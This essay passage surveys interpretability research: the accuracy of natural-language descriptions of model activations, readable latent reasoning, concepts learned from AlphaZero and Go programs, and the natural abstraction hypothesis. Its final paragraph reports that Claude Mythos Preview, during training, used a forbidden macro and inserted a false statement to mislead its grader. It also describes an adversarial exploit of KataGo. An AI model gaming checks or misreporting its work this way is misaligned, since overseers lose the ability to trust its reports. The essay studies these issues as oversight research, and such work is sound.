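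It is harder to say how often the descriptions are true, because nobody can look up what a model was computing. Researchers can check whether a description is right about the text the model was reading. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which repeats Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about people or things in it 28%, and claims about details 24%. A description of a passage on Korean history might correctly give the subject and then name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to put more trust in claims that recur over several tokens. But operators often need the details, since one wrong temperature can make a delivery plan fail.

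*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers started one pair on deliberately false summaries. By the end of training, 99.3% of its claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair that had started normally. The experiment used a small model and less training data than Anthropic had, and even the normal pair's claims were plausible only 7.6% of the time, so the figures are weak evidence about Opus. But they show that a pair can succeed at its task with descriptions that are almost entirely wrong. One possible reason is that the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may be most of what the second copy needs.

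Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that rebuilding an activation from a description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes it correctly. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies exactly one book without describing the book's argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. His system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

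Some of the fabrication may be preventable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different training signal slows the growth of false claims while keeping the descriptions just as useful. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that its answers include no indication of confidence.

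### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on questions with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess when a book was written, a blogger's age, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With almost every wording of the questions, the model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions brought out knowledge that the model had but didn't use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, so descriptions would have less to add to its performance.

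Another test is closer to what an operator needs to know. The researchers planted a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question and asked whether the hint had caused the model's wrong answer. They determined whether it had by removing the hint and running the model again. Scores improved early in training and then levelled off, and the changes that helped on most other tests didn't help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several ways of reading activations, including the method tested here, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

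Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better translation won't provide that information. If operators suspect that a note about the buyer's favourite warehouse influenced a plan, they can delete the note and ask for the plan again, which is more reliable than any translation. But they have to suspect the note first, and a translation that mentions it might help them do so.

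Describing every token of a long transcript currently takes too much computation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations over many tokens. Averaging worked well for a fabrication that ran through a whole passage, but blurred information concentrated in one place. The fatal step in a plan could be spread across many tokens or concentrated in a few, so averaging might blur it.

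### Steps that were never written

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined small models trained to reason silently with Meta's Coconut and a similar method, CODI. For each latent step, they listed the ten tokens that best matched its numbers.

In one problem, Carmen completes three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the task is to find her total time. The lists for successive latent steps include 30, then 40, then 70, which are the results a person would write down. In math problems like this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete expected solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and much less often for wrong answers.

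They also devised a method that doesn't require knowing the solution. It proposes a step, changes the numbers in the problem, and checks whether the latent step changes accordingly. It confirmed a chain for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. An operator could therefore treat the lack of a readable chain as a warning, even without knowing what had gone wrong.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that Coconut does well at logic puzzles because it explores several paths at once. The models gave almost the same answers to these puzzles without latent steps, and models that answered immediately did about as well after the same training. On the mathematics problems, where the latent steps did matter, models that wrote out their working were between 3.5 and 29.3 percentage points more accurate.

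This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read silent reasoning, but the models had learned from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their latent steps look like written ones. A larger network that developed its own silent methods, perhaps through recurrent depth, might be harder to read.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

All of these methods describe what they find in existing words, which won't be enough if a network has learned an idea that people lack. Chess is a good place to look for such ideas because Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract AlphaZero's ideas and teach them to people.

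The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero chooses a move by examining possible continuations, so they compared its internal numbers along the line it preferred with those along worse lines, and looked for a direction that consistently separated the two. They kept only concepts that passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept, which showed that the concept could be taught. Second, the concept had to be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which suggested that it was new.

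Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody gave them a name or a rule for any concept, so they had to work out the idea from the examples. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

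The experiment is too small to show how much people can learn this way. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. The score measured how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, and someone can learn to predict a program's moves without knowing why they are good.

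Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network, so their result doesn't tell us what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. That knowledge may include many ideas like the winning moves in the seven-piece endgames, for which nobody has found short reasons.

### What Go players learned

Go provides a much larger sample, though not a controlled experiment. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and within a few years professionals could train with programs of that strength at home. These programs are tool AIs in Karnofsky's sense, because they show good moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation, but a person decides what to play.

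In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a strong program would have played. Human decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and their new moves were better than those of earlier years.

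The timing makes it likely that the programs caused much of the improvement, but it doesn't show what the players learned. Some may have memorised openings, which takes little understanding, while others may have learned general ideas, such as when an early attack on a corner is worthwhile. Players also tried more new moves, which suggests they weren't simply copying old games, though they may have copied the new moves from the programs.

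In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its wins revealed that KataGo badly misjudges certain large groups of stones that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used this flaw to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. Professionals had trained with such programs for years and improved without discovering the weakness. Operators could likewise learn a lot from a planner and still miss a flaw in its judgment. Once someone had found KataGo's flaw, though, other people could understand it easily.

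### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Translation would be easier if capable systems naturally used the concepts that people use. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, says that many different kinds of learner will converge on roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Most details of a system have little effect on anything far away, so a short summary is enough for nearly all purposes. If X is the full state of one thing and Y the state of something distant, a summary f(X) is good when

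P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who knows the summary could not predict Y any better by knowing everything about X. A reservoir contains an enormous number of molecules, but its water level is almost all anyone needs to predict whether it will overflow next week. A learner of any kind would gain by having the concept of a water level.

AlphaZero is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it learned chess without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be calculated from its internal numbers with simple formulas. Networks that classify photographs also learn to detect edges in their first layers, much as cells in the visual cortex of mammals do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) found that as language models and image models improve, they increasingly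 agree about which things are similar, though the agreement is far from complete.

Evidence from language models alone is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal features for several languages, and that it shares more features across languages than a smaller model does. This fits the hypothesis, but a model trained on human writing may share human concepts simply because it copied them.

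An experiment with photographs gives the clearest evidence on the other side. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered images so slightly that people could hardly see the change, but a network classified them differently. If the network now classified a photograph of a dog as a cat, the researchers labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network only on these images, whose labels looked wrong to people, and it classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns in the altered images must therefore be real clues to what a photograph shows, even though people don't use them.

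Such examples are compatible with the hypothesis, which is only that learners will tend to share concepts. But they do show that a network may get part of its advantage from patterns that people have no words for. Schut and colleagues' results also suggest this, because they include candidates for new concepts in chess, which people had studied for centuries.

Whether operators can learn a system's concepts matters more than whether they already share them. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by working out the last digit and the rough size of the result separately, then combining them. Schools don't teach this method, but one sentence is enough to explain it. The faint patterns that systems detect in photographs may be harder to teach, because people would first have to learn to see them.

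### From short inferences to long plans

A long plan would contain thousands of steps like the one from Dallas to Texas, and errors in translating them would add up, as they do in Cyc's long arguments. The model also carries results from one part of a plan to another, so a reader would need to know what each step contains and how the steps depend on one another.

Teaching operators new concepts could shorten a chain of inference, whereas a faithful translation would keep every step. A grandmaster who has learned what makes a sacrifice sound can judge a position without examining thousands of continuations, and a good concept in economics might similarly shorten the analysis of a tax reform. But chess and Go players can test a new idea in a few hours and play thousands of games in a career. Operators can't try thousands of tax reforms, so they would find it much harder to tell a real insight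 from a persuasive mistake.

These tools are better suited to finding a particular problem than to following a whole argument. During training, Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro, a shortcut in code, after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its written output didn't explain this line, but descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead whatever was grading the work. The investigators could confirm that the program contained a macro and that the line was false without relying on the descriptions. An operator could treat a translated hint about a plan like a monitor's report of a flaw, which is useful only if the operator can check it.
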